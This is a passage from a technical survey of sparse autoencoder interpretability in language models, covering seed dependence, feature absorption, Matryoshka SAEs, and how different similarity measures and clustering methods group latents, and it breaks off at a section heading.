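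Better evidence comes from treating the subspace as the unit. A subspace-aware SAE trained on Mistral 7B activates directions together in groups of eight. On prompts that called for a month, removing the component of the activation in one group's subspace cut the probability that the model would name one from 86.1% to 40.9%. For weekdays, removing the component in a different group's subspace cut it from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing other groups or random subspaces changed little. In GPT-2, a simple classifier identified which member of a family was present, such as which weekday or colour, with 86.2% accuracy from one group of six directions, compared with 68.9% from up to six latents of the best ordinary SAE.

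These groups reconstruct activations a little less well than ordinary latents, and their labels score lower. They may also merge things that the model represents separately. For example, one GPT-2 group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of the subspace. A single latent can be too fine a unit, but the researcher chooses the number of directions in a group, so a subspace can also be too coarse.

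### Is the weekday circle really a circle?

Weekdays are the standard example of a feature with several dimensions, but recent work questions how far the example holds. If the weekday circle were a continuous feature that latents only sample, activations between Monday and Tuesday should be meaningful and should occur in ordinary text. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) checked this with 16-token excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday. On the plane of the circle, the activations were scattered around the seven days.

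The scatter might mean that context moves a day part of the way towards its neighbour, or that context shifts all seven days together, regardless of which weekday it is. To find out which, the researchers replaced the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each to remove any shift the days have in common. They concluded that context mostly moves the days together and does not systematically rotate them into the gaps.

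The seven days may therefore be seven separate points that the model has arranged in a circle. The model can still use that arrangement for arithmetic, as Engels and colleagues found. If the days are separate points, seven latents would be a reasonable list of what ordinary text contains, but the plane would be a better unit for explaining how the model counts days.

Peng and colleagues raise a different objection. They show that curves and surfaces can arise from features that are each a single direction, as long as the features tend to activate in a pattern. For example, if a "winter" feature fades as a "spring" feature grows, the activations trace a curve between the two. In the embedding models they studied, small sets of latents reproduced curved arrangements of dates and of colours. So a curved arrangement alone doesn't establish that the model has an indivisible multidimensional feature.

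### Different seeds, different latents

If there is one list of true features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should contain the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They called a latent shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

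Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs of about 32,000 latents on the small research model Pythia 160M, using different random seeds. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as they added seeds and seemed to level off above zero.

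Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. Shared latents had better labels on average, but one unmatched latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test. A single training run therefore misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

Agreement between SAEs fell as width grew and as more latents were active, and it rose with longer training. SAEs trained with a penalty on summed strength agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty had found more than 90% of latents in common. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope release used the same seed, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect shared starting weights.

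Seed dependence is evidence against treating any one dictionary as the list of true features. It is weaker evidence against the existence of such a list, because SAE training can get stuck in many different solutions. It also fits the other two readings, since training might settle on different composites each time or cut the same circle into arcs at different places. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a universal list of features.

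The results are more encouraging when the training data changes. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text and found that 26 to 59% of decoder directions matched between pairs. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% of directions matched, and usually almost none did. So a good deal of the structure SAEs find is stable, even though much of each dictionary changes.

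### When can an SAE recover a model's features?

In 2026, several researchers tried to work out what has to be true for an SAE to find features that really exist. Peng and colleagues assume that each activation is a combination of at most *K* directions from a fixed list. They also assume that different sparse combinations never produce the same activation, that every combination of *K* features occurs, and that the strengths within each combination vary freely. They prove that no other dictionary describes all the activations exactly with fewer than *K* active latents. A dictionary with fewer entries than the true list would need at least 2*K* active latents on some inputs.

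This seems to contradict the coloured shapes, where nine composites need one active latent and six basic ones need two. The difference is in the strengths. A "blue square" latent has a fixed ratio of blue to square. If every blue square is equally blue and equally square, one latent is enough. If some are vividly blue and barely square, the latent points in slightly the wrong direction for most of them, and no finite set of composites fits them all exactly. Composites therefore pay off most when features occur together in steady proportions. (They can still pay off otherwise, because real SAEs tolerate some error.)

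Their guarantee for narrower SAEs covers only the most common features, and its conditions are easy to violate. For any two features, the first must sometimes occur without the second. The SAE must also come close to the lowest possible loss and allow the right number of active latents, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

Their account also changes what "finest" means. A latent at width 4,096 fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. At width 131,072, separate latents covered these. But the widest SAE also had both broad latents, such as one for food, and narrow ones, such as one for hash browns. If the model's features include both, the most specific latents are no more basic than the general ones. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their widest SAE as stand-ins for true features when they decompose narrow-SAE latents. These examples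 therefore illustrate the theory but can't show that the widest SAE's latents are indivisible.

Dorrell is less hopeful about broad and narrow latents coexisting. For an SAE with a penalty on summed strength, Dorrell derives a condition that any two latents in an optimal dictionary must meet. The condition uses the second latent's activity, shifted so that its average is zero and rescaled so that its lowest value is −1. The negative of the cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of these rescaled values when the first latent is off.

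Suppose the latents are "dog" and "labrador". Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its rescaled activity is always −1. The cosine between their directions must then be exactly 1, which would make the directions identical, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both as separate directions. It can contain "labrador" and "dogs other than labradors", because those never fire together. Sparse features that vary independently pass the condition at any angle, and so do mutually exclusive categories if each is absent at least half the time.

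Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used for training, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. An optimal dictionary must meet the condition, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is optimal or show whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

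The two theories differ on "dog" and "labrador" largely because they enforce sparsity differently. Dorrell's SAE penalizes all latent activity, so it switches "dog" off whenever "labrador" alone is enough. Peng and colleagues limit the number of active latents but don't penalize their strength, so keeping "dog" on adds no penalty if the limit is generous. Even then, only the firing pattern is fixed. The "labrador" direction can include more or less of the "dog" direction, with the strength of "dog" adjusting to compensate. An analyst could therefore find two dictionaries with identical firing patterns that differ in which latents have similar directions.

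### Telling the readings apart

All three readings predict high similarity between sibling latents, so finding it doesn't show which reading is right. A successful decomposition doesn't show this either. For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the Tuesday direction equals about 0.8 times the sum of the Monday and Wednesday directions. A meta-SAE could therefore decompose Tuesday into Monday and Wednesday, although nobody would call Tuesday a composite of the two.

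A more informative experiment would retrain the SAE with several seeds while allowing more latents to be active at once. If the fine latents are true features, they should reappear in every run. If they are composites, they should split into the same simpler latents each time, as "blue square" would into "blue" and "square". If they belong to a feature with several dimensions, the individual latents could change from seed to seed while the subspace they span stays the same, because many different sets of directions can span the same subspace. A researcher would have to compare the subspaces as well as the latents to notice this.

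Interventions on the model could then test the answer. If the Einstein latent is a composite, changing its "German" part should change what the model says about his nationality but not his profession, and whatever remains after removing the shared parts should have little effect. If the remainder still affects facts specific to Einstein, the latent has content of its own. For a feature with several dimensions, intermediate positions should have intermediate effects and occur in ordinary text. Positions between weekdays don't seem to occur in ordinary text. Age may be a better candidate, since *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* reports that moving an activation along a curve for age in Mistral 7B made "senior" more likely relative to "child".

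The answer may differ from latent to latent. A single dictionary could easily contain one latent that matches a true feature, one that is a composite, and one that covers an arc of a circle, all with equally convincing labels. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

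## Why does a broad latent fail to fire where it should?

A broad latent can match a real feature and still stay off on many inputs where the feature is present, because a more specific latent represents the feature there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. They found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fires instead.

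They compared both latents with a "starts with S" direction, found by training a linear probe (a simple classifier) on the model's activations. The "short" latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with this direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the direction as the main latent does. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

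### The arithmetic of absorption

Let *p* be the direction of a parent feature, such as "starts with S", and let *c* be the direction that a child feature, such as "short", adds to it. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The child never occurs without the parent, so the possible inputs are *p* and *p* + *c*.

An analyst would like one latent along p and one along c. Reconstructing p + c then takes both, for a total strength of 2. But the SAE could instead have one latent along p and one along (p + c)/√2, which reconstructs p + c on its own at a strength of √2. As with the "blue square" latent, both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, so training favours the second, which has the lower total strength. Its parent latent, along p, is off whenever the child is present. Training a TopK SAE also favours absorption, because absorption frees one of the *K* places for another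 latent.

Here, though, the SAE can activate fewer latents without needing more latents in total. If the child feature never occurs without the parent, two latents cover every case, one for the parent with the child and one for the parent without it. A "blue square" latent does add to the total, because blue things are not always square and the SAE still needs latents for other blue things and other squares.

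The parent latent stays off when the child is present if its encoder direction is p − c, which gives 1 on the input p and 0 on p + c. Its decoder direction can still be exactly p, so an analyst who checked only the decoder would see a perfect match with the feature and miss that the latent doesn't fire on p + c.

Absorption can also be partial. If the encoder reads along p − δc, with δ between 0 and 1, the parent latent fires at strength 1 − δ when the child is present, and the child latent supplies the rest. The total strength is

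(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ rises, so there is no intermediate point at which the incentive runs out. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, prove a more general version. (The proof by Chanin and colleagues lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1, so the total falls from 2 to 1.)

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four orthogonal features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent. When the child occurred with the parent only 95% of the time, absorption was partial, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both were present.

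Although absorption can lower the loss, training may not reach the best solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained SAEs on 256 artificial features packed into 64 dimensions, with up to half of the features occurring only alongside a parent. In 3,500 training runs, no SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met a strict definition of a merged pair. In the 200 runs that followed the planned protocol exactly, the SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly but activated 10 to 28 times as much of the dictionary as the true features required. We therefore need experiments on real models to measure how common absorption is.

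### The first-letter task

Spelling is a good test because each token's first letter is known. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete in the same way, and recorded the activations at the new word. They trained a probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. For each letter, they found the latent in each SAE whose encoder direction was closest to the probe and used it as a detector for that letter.

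They tested all of Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for the model's main activations at widths of about 16,000 and 65,000. None matched the probes on F1, a score that combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the tokens it should fire on where it does fire). SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. The best L0 varied by letter, but on average it was about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second.

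Low recall can have harmless causes. One SAE had separate latents for lowercase "l" and capital "L", which is ordinary feature splitting, and an analyst can easily find both. To isolate absorption, Chanin and colleagues first collected all the latents that noticeably improved detection of a letter. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than the rest, and its direction had at least a small component along the probe. The absorption rate is

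number of absorbed tokens / number of tokens the probe classifies correctly

The absorption rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Absorption also appeared in SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, including TopK SAEs. The measure's thresholds came from inspecting examples. Chanin and colleagues consider the measure an underestimate because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed content or the parent still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the spelling information to a later token.

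Using a narrower SAE to avoid this problem is risky. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features mixes correlated features together, and that this gets worse as the SAE gets narrower.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) returned to the task in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, using 36 SAEs for the same model. The absorption rate had a correlation of 0.95 with the misses that another latent took over, but only 0.15 with misses in general. Low recall alone is therefore poor evidence of absorption.

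They also found that absorption is often spread across many latents. The absorbing latents were mostly for words or stems, and each accounted for only about 1% of the parent's misses, though together they accounted for 50 to 71%. About half the tokens they fired on did not begin with the parent's letter. In one TopK SAE, the S latent missed 682 tokens, and 306 of those were absorbed by a latent for the fragment "st", which also fires on "estanding". So an absorbing latent need not be a true child of the parent, in the way that "short" is a child of "starts with S".

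In the TopK SAEs, the parent usually had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other latents scored higher. An analyst could recover some of the missed activations by reading the scores before the SAE discards all but the top *K*.

### A formula for when one latent replaces a family

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, derive the sparsity penalty at which it becomes cheaper to represent a family of related concepts with one shared latent than with a latent for each member. Suppose the family is fruit, and each member has the direction

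uᵢ = v + αrᵢ

where *v* is the shared fruit direction, rᵢ is what is specific to apple, banana or pear, and α sets the size of the specific part. The directions *v* and rᵢ all have length 1 and are at right angles. If *k* members are present at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, and each active latent costs λ.

Using a latent for each member gives a perfect reconstruction at a cost of λk. Using only a latent along *v* costs λ but loses the specific parts, which adds an error of α²k. The two costs are equal at

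λc = α²k/(k − 1)

and above this value the shared latent is cheaper. For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two members present and about 0.31 with five.

*HiPACE* also calls this outcome absorption, but it is almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues describe. Here the general latent replaces the specific ones, whereas in their example the specific "short" latent fires in place of the general "starts with S" latent. The formula has no finite threshold for a single member (k = 1), because the specific latent has a loss of λ and the general one has a loss of λ + α², so the specific latent's loss is always lower. That latent points along v + αr, which already contains the parent direction, so it is an absorbing latent in the earlier sense. The formula therefore can't predict how often a letter latent will miss a word.

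The evidence for the formula is strongest on artificial data. In trained TopK SAEs, the change came within one step of the predicted sparsity budget in 12 of 16 settings. The other four involved families of 16, for which the SAEs learned a mixture of shared and specific latents. On Pythia 160M, the preregistered test by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues failed, with a correlation of +0.41 instead of the required −0.6 or lower. They then developed a different measure, which compares how well decoder directions match a family's shared direction with how well they match its members' directions. On new families, this measure correlated with the predicted threshold at −0.605 in layer 6 and −0.914 in layer 11. This supports a link between family structure and the dictionary, but it doesn't confirm the formula, because the test used the size of the whole family in place of *k*.

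### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy for absorption changes the training loss so that the broad latents have to work without help from the specific ones. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several nested dictionaries at once. For Gemma 2 2B, the smallest dictionary was the first 2,048 latents, the next was the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The main part of the loss is the sum of their reconstruction errors:

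L(x) = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, and the sum runs over the chosen sizes.

Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for the parent p but none for the child c. On the input p + c, its squared error is 1 if the parent latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption would therefore make the small dictionary worse, however much it helped the large one. If the parent latent fires, the best use of a later latent is to add c alone.

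In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female names and on words such as "she" and "girl". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had specific latents for both names, but its general female latents still fired on them.

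On the first-letter task with Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an otherwise similar BatchTopK SAE, which applies the TopK limit on average across a batch. The Matryoshka SAE also needed about one latent per letter, compared with three. But it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

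*SynthSAEBench* (2026) supports this independently. On artificial data with known features, it found that Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents of the five types tested, despite poor reconstruction. But the researcher chooses the nested dictionary sizes, which determine the coarser levels at which the SAE must be able to describe its input. The small inner dictionaries may also be prone to the mixing that affects narrow SAEs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the same latents are not guaranteed to recur across training runs or sparsity levels.

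### Remedies from 2026

In *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with "..." to break up the co-occurrence patterns that encourage absorption. They applied this masking to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents. The table gives their absorption scores for Gemma 2 2B. A higher score means less absorption.

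| L0 | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.8 | 94.6 |
| 40 | 97.4 | 98.8 |
| 80 | 99.0 | 97.3 |
| 160 | 99.2 | 99.0 |

Masking helped the sparser SAEs, where absorption was worst, and slightly hurt the others. It made reconstruction only a little worse. On Pythia 160M at an L0 of 20, the variance explained fell from 72.2% to 71.3%, though masking half the tokens lowered it to 69.5%.

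Jin and colleagues instead compare latents across a whole batch of inputs and add a penalty for dividing one feature between two latents with similar decoder directions. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Their mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked. The penalty discourages absorption only once absorption passes a certain level, which is about a tenth of the parent's content for a typical pair. The method also relies on similar decoder directions being a sign of redundancy, which Levinson's results suggest is not always the case.

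Most of these comparisons use the first-letter task, so it is less clear how much the remedies help with features such as deception or bias. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) audited several standard SAE measures but left out the absorption metric because it measures one specific failure rather than general quality.

### Testing a parent with its children

A label can fit all of a latent's strongest examples and still mislead about when the latent fires. The top examples for the S latent might all begin with S, but "short" would never appear among them because the latent doesn't fire on it. To find such missing cases, an analyst has to choose test examples by the concept, such as a list of words beginning with S, rather than by the latent's activity. The same applies when testing a safety monitor that relies on a single latent for deception.

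The next step is to find which latents fire on the parent's misses and check whether they carry the parent's content. Searching for latents that fire only when the parent does will not find them, because absorption stops the two from firing together. Such a search can also turn up false children. *Tree SAE* describes a latent that fired only where its supposed parent was weakly active, on text unrelated to the parent's concept.

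Adding the child latents to the group improves recall but can reduce precision. In the TopK example, adding the "st" latent to the S group would recover 306 of the 682 misses, but would also make the group fire on "estanding". A better rule is to weight each latent's activity by how much of the parent direction it adds. The "short" latent would then count for about as much as the main S latent, because its higher activation makes up for its smaller component along that direction. This rule requires a good estimate of the parent direction, which in the first-letter task came from a probe trained on labelled examples. An analyst who has such a probe may do better to use it as the detector and use the latents to explain what it detects.

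Interventions also need to be checked token by token. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma 2 2B named by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another. In the best SAEs this worked well on average, but the edit succeeded completely on some tokens and had no effect on others.

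## Do different ways of measuring similarity give the same groups?

Similarity measures often disagree because each compares a different property of a latent, such as the direction it adds, the tokens it fires on, or the label a language model wrote for it. For example, absorption stops a parent latent from firing alongside its child, so grouping latents by when they fire will separate the two, while grouping them by decoder direction may put them together. The measures agree more than chance would predict when an analyst asks for only two or three very broad groups, but the agreement can almost disappear with ten.

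### Four measures

*Decoder cosine* is the cosine similarity of two latents' decoder directions, cos(dᵢ, dⱼ). Two latents are similar by this measure if they add nearly the same vector to the reconstruction. An analyst can compute it from the SAE's weights without running the model on any text.

*Masked activation cosine* compares when and how strongly two latents fire. Let aᵢ be the list of latent *i*'s activations over a sample of tokens, and Tᵢ the set of tokens on which it fires. The measure is

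M(i, j) = max(cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) over Tᵢ, cos(aᵢ, aⱼ) over Tⱼ)

Bricken and colleagues introduced masked cosine similarity, which compares two latents' activations only on the tokens where one of them fires. This lets a rare latent score highly with a common one. Suppose a parent latent fires on 1,000 tokens, and its child fires on 50 of those at the same strength. Their ordinary activation cosine is 0.22, but their masked cosine on the child's tokens is 1. However, a latent that fires steadily on almost every token will also score highly with many unrelated latents. Bussmann and colleagues drew trees of latents using a one-way version, which takes the cosine over the tokens where latent B fires and multiplies it by the ratio of B's maximum activation to A's. They hoped the ratio would reduce the weight of latents that barely activate, and they kept only links above 0.6.

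*Jaccard overlap* ignores strength and compares the sets of tokens:

J(i, j) = |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / |Tᵢ ∪ Tⱼ|

It is 1 if two latents fire on exactly the same tokens and 0 if they never fire together. The parent and child above score only 0.05 because the parent also fires on many other tokens.

*Label similarity* is the cosine between text embeddings of the latents' labels:

cos(E(lᵢ), E(lⱼ))

Here lᵢ is the label of latent *i*, and *E* is an embedding model that turns text into a vector. Two latents count as similar if *E* maps their labels to nearby vectors.

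### Three latents and two groupings

Suppose a broad San Francisco latent has split in two. Latent A fires on the city's name in travel writing, and latent B fires on it in sports reports. Their decoder cosine is 0.8, but they never fire on the same token. Latent C fires on the names of tourist destinations. A and B each fire on 100 tokens, and C fires on 120, of which it shares 80 with A. The decoder cosine between A and C is only 0.1. If every firing has the same strength, the scores are:

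| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Masked activation cosine | 0 | 0.89 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0 | 0.57 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, decoder cosine groups A with B, while both firing measures group A with C. Label similarity could group A with either one, since A's label shares a place with B's and a subject with C's. The decoder grouping is better for counting the SAE's latents for San Francisco, and the firing measures are better for finding which latents are active together on travel writing.

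Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two kinds of measure can disagree completely, using two constructions. In the first, a property varies in strength along a single direction. One latent fires when the strength is at most 2 and another fires when it is higher, so their decoder cosine is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In the second, two properties at right angles always occur together at equal strength, so the decoder cosine is 0 and the activation similarity is 1.

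The measures can agree much more closely on real latents. The close agreement that Leask and colleagues found in GPT-2 for pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5 amounts to a coefficient of determination of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. But they compared latents across two dictionaries, where a similar pair is often two versions of the same latent. Within one dictionary, the sparsity penalty discourages two latents with nearly the same direction from firing together, so the agreement may not hold.

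### How to count firing together

A and B never fire on the same token, but they might often fire in the same article. Latents for Monday and Tuesday would probably behave like this too. Counting shared documents instead of shared tokens could therefore produce quite different groups.

The choice of formula also affects the similarity score. When the same parent and child are compared over 100,000 blocks of text instead of over tokens, their overlap coefficient (the number of shared blocks divided by the size of the smaller set) is 1, the maximum, but their phi coefficient (the ordinary correlation between two on/off records) is 0.22. The simple matching coefficient is a poor choice for sparse data because it counts blocks where both latents are off as agreement. Two latents that each fire on 50 of the 100,000 blocks, but never together, would score 0.999.

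Co-firing measures also need a lot of text. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted how often latents in adjacent layers fired together. For one pair of layers, at least 96% of latent pairs fired together ten times or fewer in 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the share was still 86%. The paper used 10 million because going to 100 million changed the similarity scores by only 0.00019 on average. But that average includes a great many pairs with almost no relationship, so the scores for rare latents could still be quite wrong.

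### Spectral clustering

Turning pairwise scores into groups takes another method. Spectral clustering treats latents as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar latents. In its basic form, it computes the matrix

L = D − W

where *W* holds the similarities and *D* has each latent's total similarity on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of *L* with the smallest eigenvalues give each latent a few coordinates, and strongly linked latents get similar coordinates. A simpler method, k-means, then sorts the latents into *k* groups around *k* central points. The analyst chooses *k*.

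Two latents can end up in the same group without a direct link. If a general San Francisco latent fires alongside both A and B, spectral clustering on co-firing may group A and B through it. If A and B have absorbed the general latent, it no longer fires alongside them and can't connect them.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) applied spectral clustering to an SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. They ran 50,000 documents through the model and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with Jaccard, phi and three other co-occurrence measures.

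They then clustered the same latents by decoder cosine. Phi gave the groups that best matched these clusters, with agreement 954 standard deviations above that of shuffled groups. A simple classifier could also predict a latent's co-firing group from its decoder direction, with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Chance can't explain these results, but the groupings may still differ substantially, because even a weak relationship is highly significant across thousands of latents. Latents with similar directions tended to fire together, but less so in the model's first layer than in layer 12.

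### Co-occurrence families

Spectral clustering puts every latent in a group, however loosely it belongs. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead looked for small families of latents, each with a frequently active parent and children that are active less often. Their SAEs took embeddings of whole abstracts as input, about 272,000 from astronomy and 153,000 from computer science, so two latents co-occurred if they were active on the same abstract.

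For each pair of latents, they computed

Cᵢⱼ / fᵢ

where Cᵢⱼ is the number of abstracts on which both fire and fᵢ is the number on which *i* fires. They dropped links of 0.1 or less, then built a maximum spanning tree, which keeps the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop. Each remaining link pointed from the more common latent to the rarer one, and a family was everything reachable from a latent with no incoming link. They removed the parents and repeated the procedure, three rounds in all, to find smaller families inside larger ones.

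The median family had five to seven latents. In astronomy, parents fired with their children about 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with one another, depending on the SAE. In computer science the ratio was 1.2 to 3.5, and at 1.2 the children fired together almost as often as with the parent. The astronomy families therefore fit the description "one parent with separate children" much better.

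The tree shape comes partly from the method, as it does in the branching diagrams (dendrograms) that hierarchical clustering produces. O'Neill and colleagues considered only latents whose labels predicted their firing well, and 23 to 41% of latents belonged to a family that met the same standard. An analyst therefore can't use these families to divide the whole dictionary.

Dividing co-occurrence by one latent's frequency penalizes rare children less than Jaccard overlap does. It also tolerates some absorption, since the link can remain if the parent fires on more than a tenth of the child's abstracts. If absorption is complete, the child drops out of the family.

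### The graph-kernel study

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) compares several similarity measures on the same 2,048 latents from a GPT-2 small SAE. Its own measure represents each latent as a graph. The nodes are the 30 most frequent tokens in the text around the latent's strong activations, and links join tokens that appear together at least three times. A graph kernel, a function that scores how similar two graphs are, then compares the patterns of links and frequencies, so two latents can match even if they fire near entirely different words.

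They sorted the latents into ten clusters with each measure. To score the clusters, they gave each latent a type based on its most frequent tokens, such as "symbolic" for punctuation and digits or "alphabetic" for letters. Overall purity is the share of latents whose type is the most common in their cluster. Alphabetic purity is the average purity of the clusters where "alphabetic" is the most common type, or zero if there are none. The last column gives the adjusted Rand index between each grouping and the graph kernel's, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance agreement.

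| Measure | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity | Agreement with graph kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph kernel | 0.757 | 0.500 | n/a |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Token counts | 0.853 | 0.755 | 0.208 |
| Token co-occurrence | 0.769 | 0.729 | 0.030 |
| Jaccard overlap of top tokens | 0.839 | 0.658 | 0.190 |

The purity scores are less informative than they look. Symbolic latents seem to be the most common type in every decoder cluster. If so, the decoder score of 0.754 is the share of symbolic latents in the sample, and a single cluster of all 2,048 latents would score the same. The graph kernel scores barely higher. It finds one alphabetic cluster, but about half of that cluster's members have another type. The token-based measures score highest partly because the types come from the same top tokens that those measures compare.

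The agreement column is more useful, and it shows that a latent's decoder cluster barely predicts its graph-kernel cluster. Li and colleagues found broad agreement, but they compared decoder directions with co-firing and used far fewer groups, so the results don't conflict. The graph-kernel result also covers only one layer of a small model and about 79,000 tokens of template-generated text.

### Grouping latents by their labels

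Label similarity is popular because it takes little compute and produces groups that are easy to read. It also works for latents from different layers or models, whose decoder directions may not be comparable. But it compares only the labels, so errors in them carry over into the groups. The groups also depend on which phrases the embedding model places close together.

Label quality can differ a lot between subjects. O'Neill and colleagues tested how well their labels predicted firing on new abstracts. The median correlation between predicted and actual firing was 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy but 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science. Each latent's score came from only six abstracts, so the individual scores are noisy. Still, the same grouping method would start from noticeably worse descriptions in computer science. Correlations were higher for narrower, sparser SAEs, which suggests that broad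 latents are easier to label. Groups based on labels may therefore become less reliable as the units become finer.

A better way to test whether labels affect the result is to change only the labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a search method that finds latents whose labels resemble a query, then ranks documents by those latents' activations. Relabelling all the latents using a general text collection and chatbot conversations improved search on datasets that resembled those sources. The latents hadn't changed, so the source of the labelling passages must have affected which latents the search picked. The source would presumably affect clusters of labels too.

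The embedding model adds its own bias, usually towards topic. The same researchers clustered 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Ordinary text embeddings grouped the solutions by subject, such as time, money or counting objects. An embedding model that accepts instructions also grouped them mostly by subject, even when the instruction was to group by reasoning style. The researchers then selected the 500 latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" and compared solutions by which of those latents were active. This grouped the solutions by style. For example, one group used "first" and "then", and another used "so" and "since".

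In another test, the query was "model stuck in repetitive loop". Text embeddings returned a document about repetitive loops, while the SAE method returned one that repeated itself. Both tests embedded documents rather than labels, so they are only indirect evidence about label clusters. But the same confusion could easily arise with labels, because a latent that fires when someone discusses deception and one that fires when the model is being deceptive could have very similar descriptions. An analyst looking for signs of deception would need to distinguish them.

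Label similarity and co-firing can also give different groups on real text. The researchers searched for pairs of latents that often occurred together but had dissimilar labels. In a large text collection, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software because the collection included Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Co-firing would group these latents, while label similarity would not, but the group would reflect the text's source more than any shared meaning.

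Some latents have no label. The SAE in that study, from the interpretability company Goodfire, had 65,536 latents, but the researchers found labels for only 61,521. They suggest this may be because Goodfire had removed many harmful features. Grouping by label would leave out the other 4,015 without warning, including some that a safety researcher might particularly want to see.

Label similarity can still work well for finding candidate latents, as the mathematics example shows. To test label clusters directly, an analyst could check whether their members activate on similar text or have similar effects on the model. The analyst should also repeat the grouping with new labels and a different embedding model to see which clusters reappear.

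### Whole active sets

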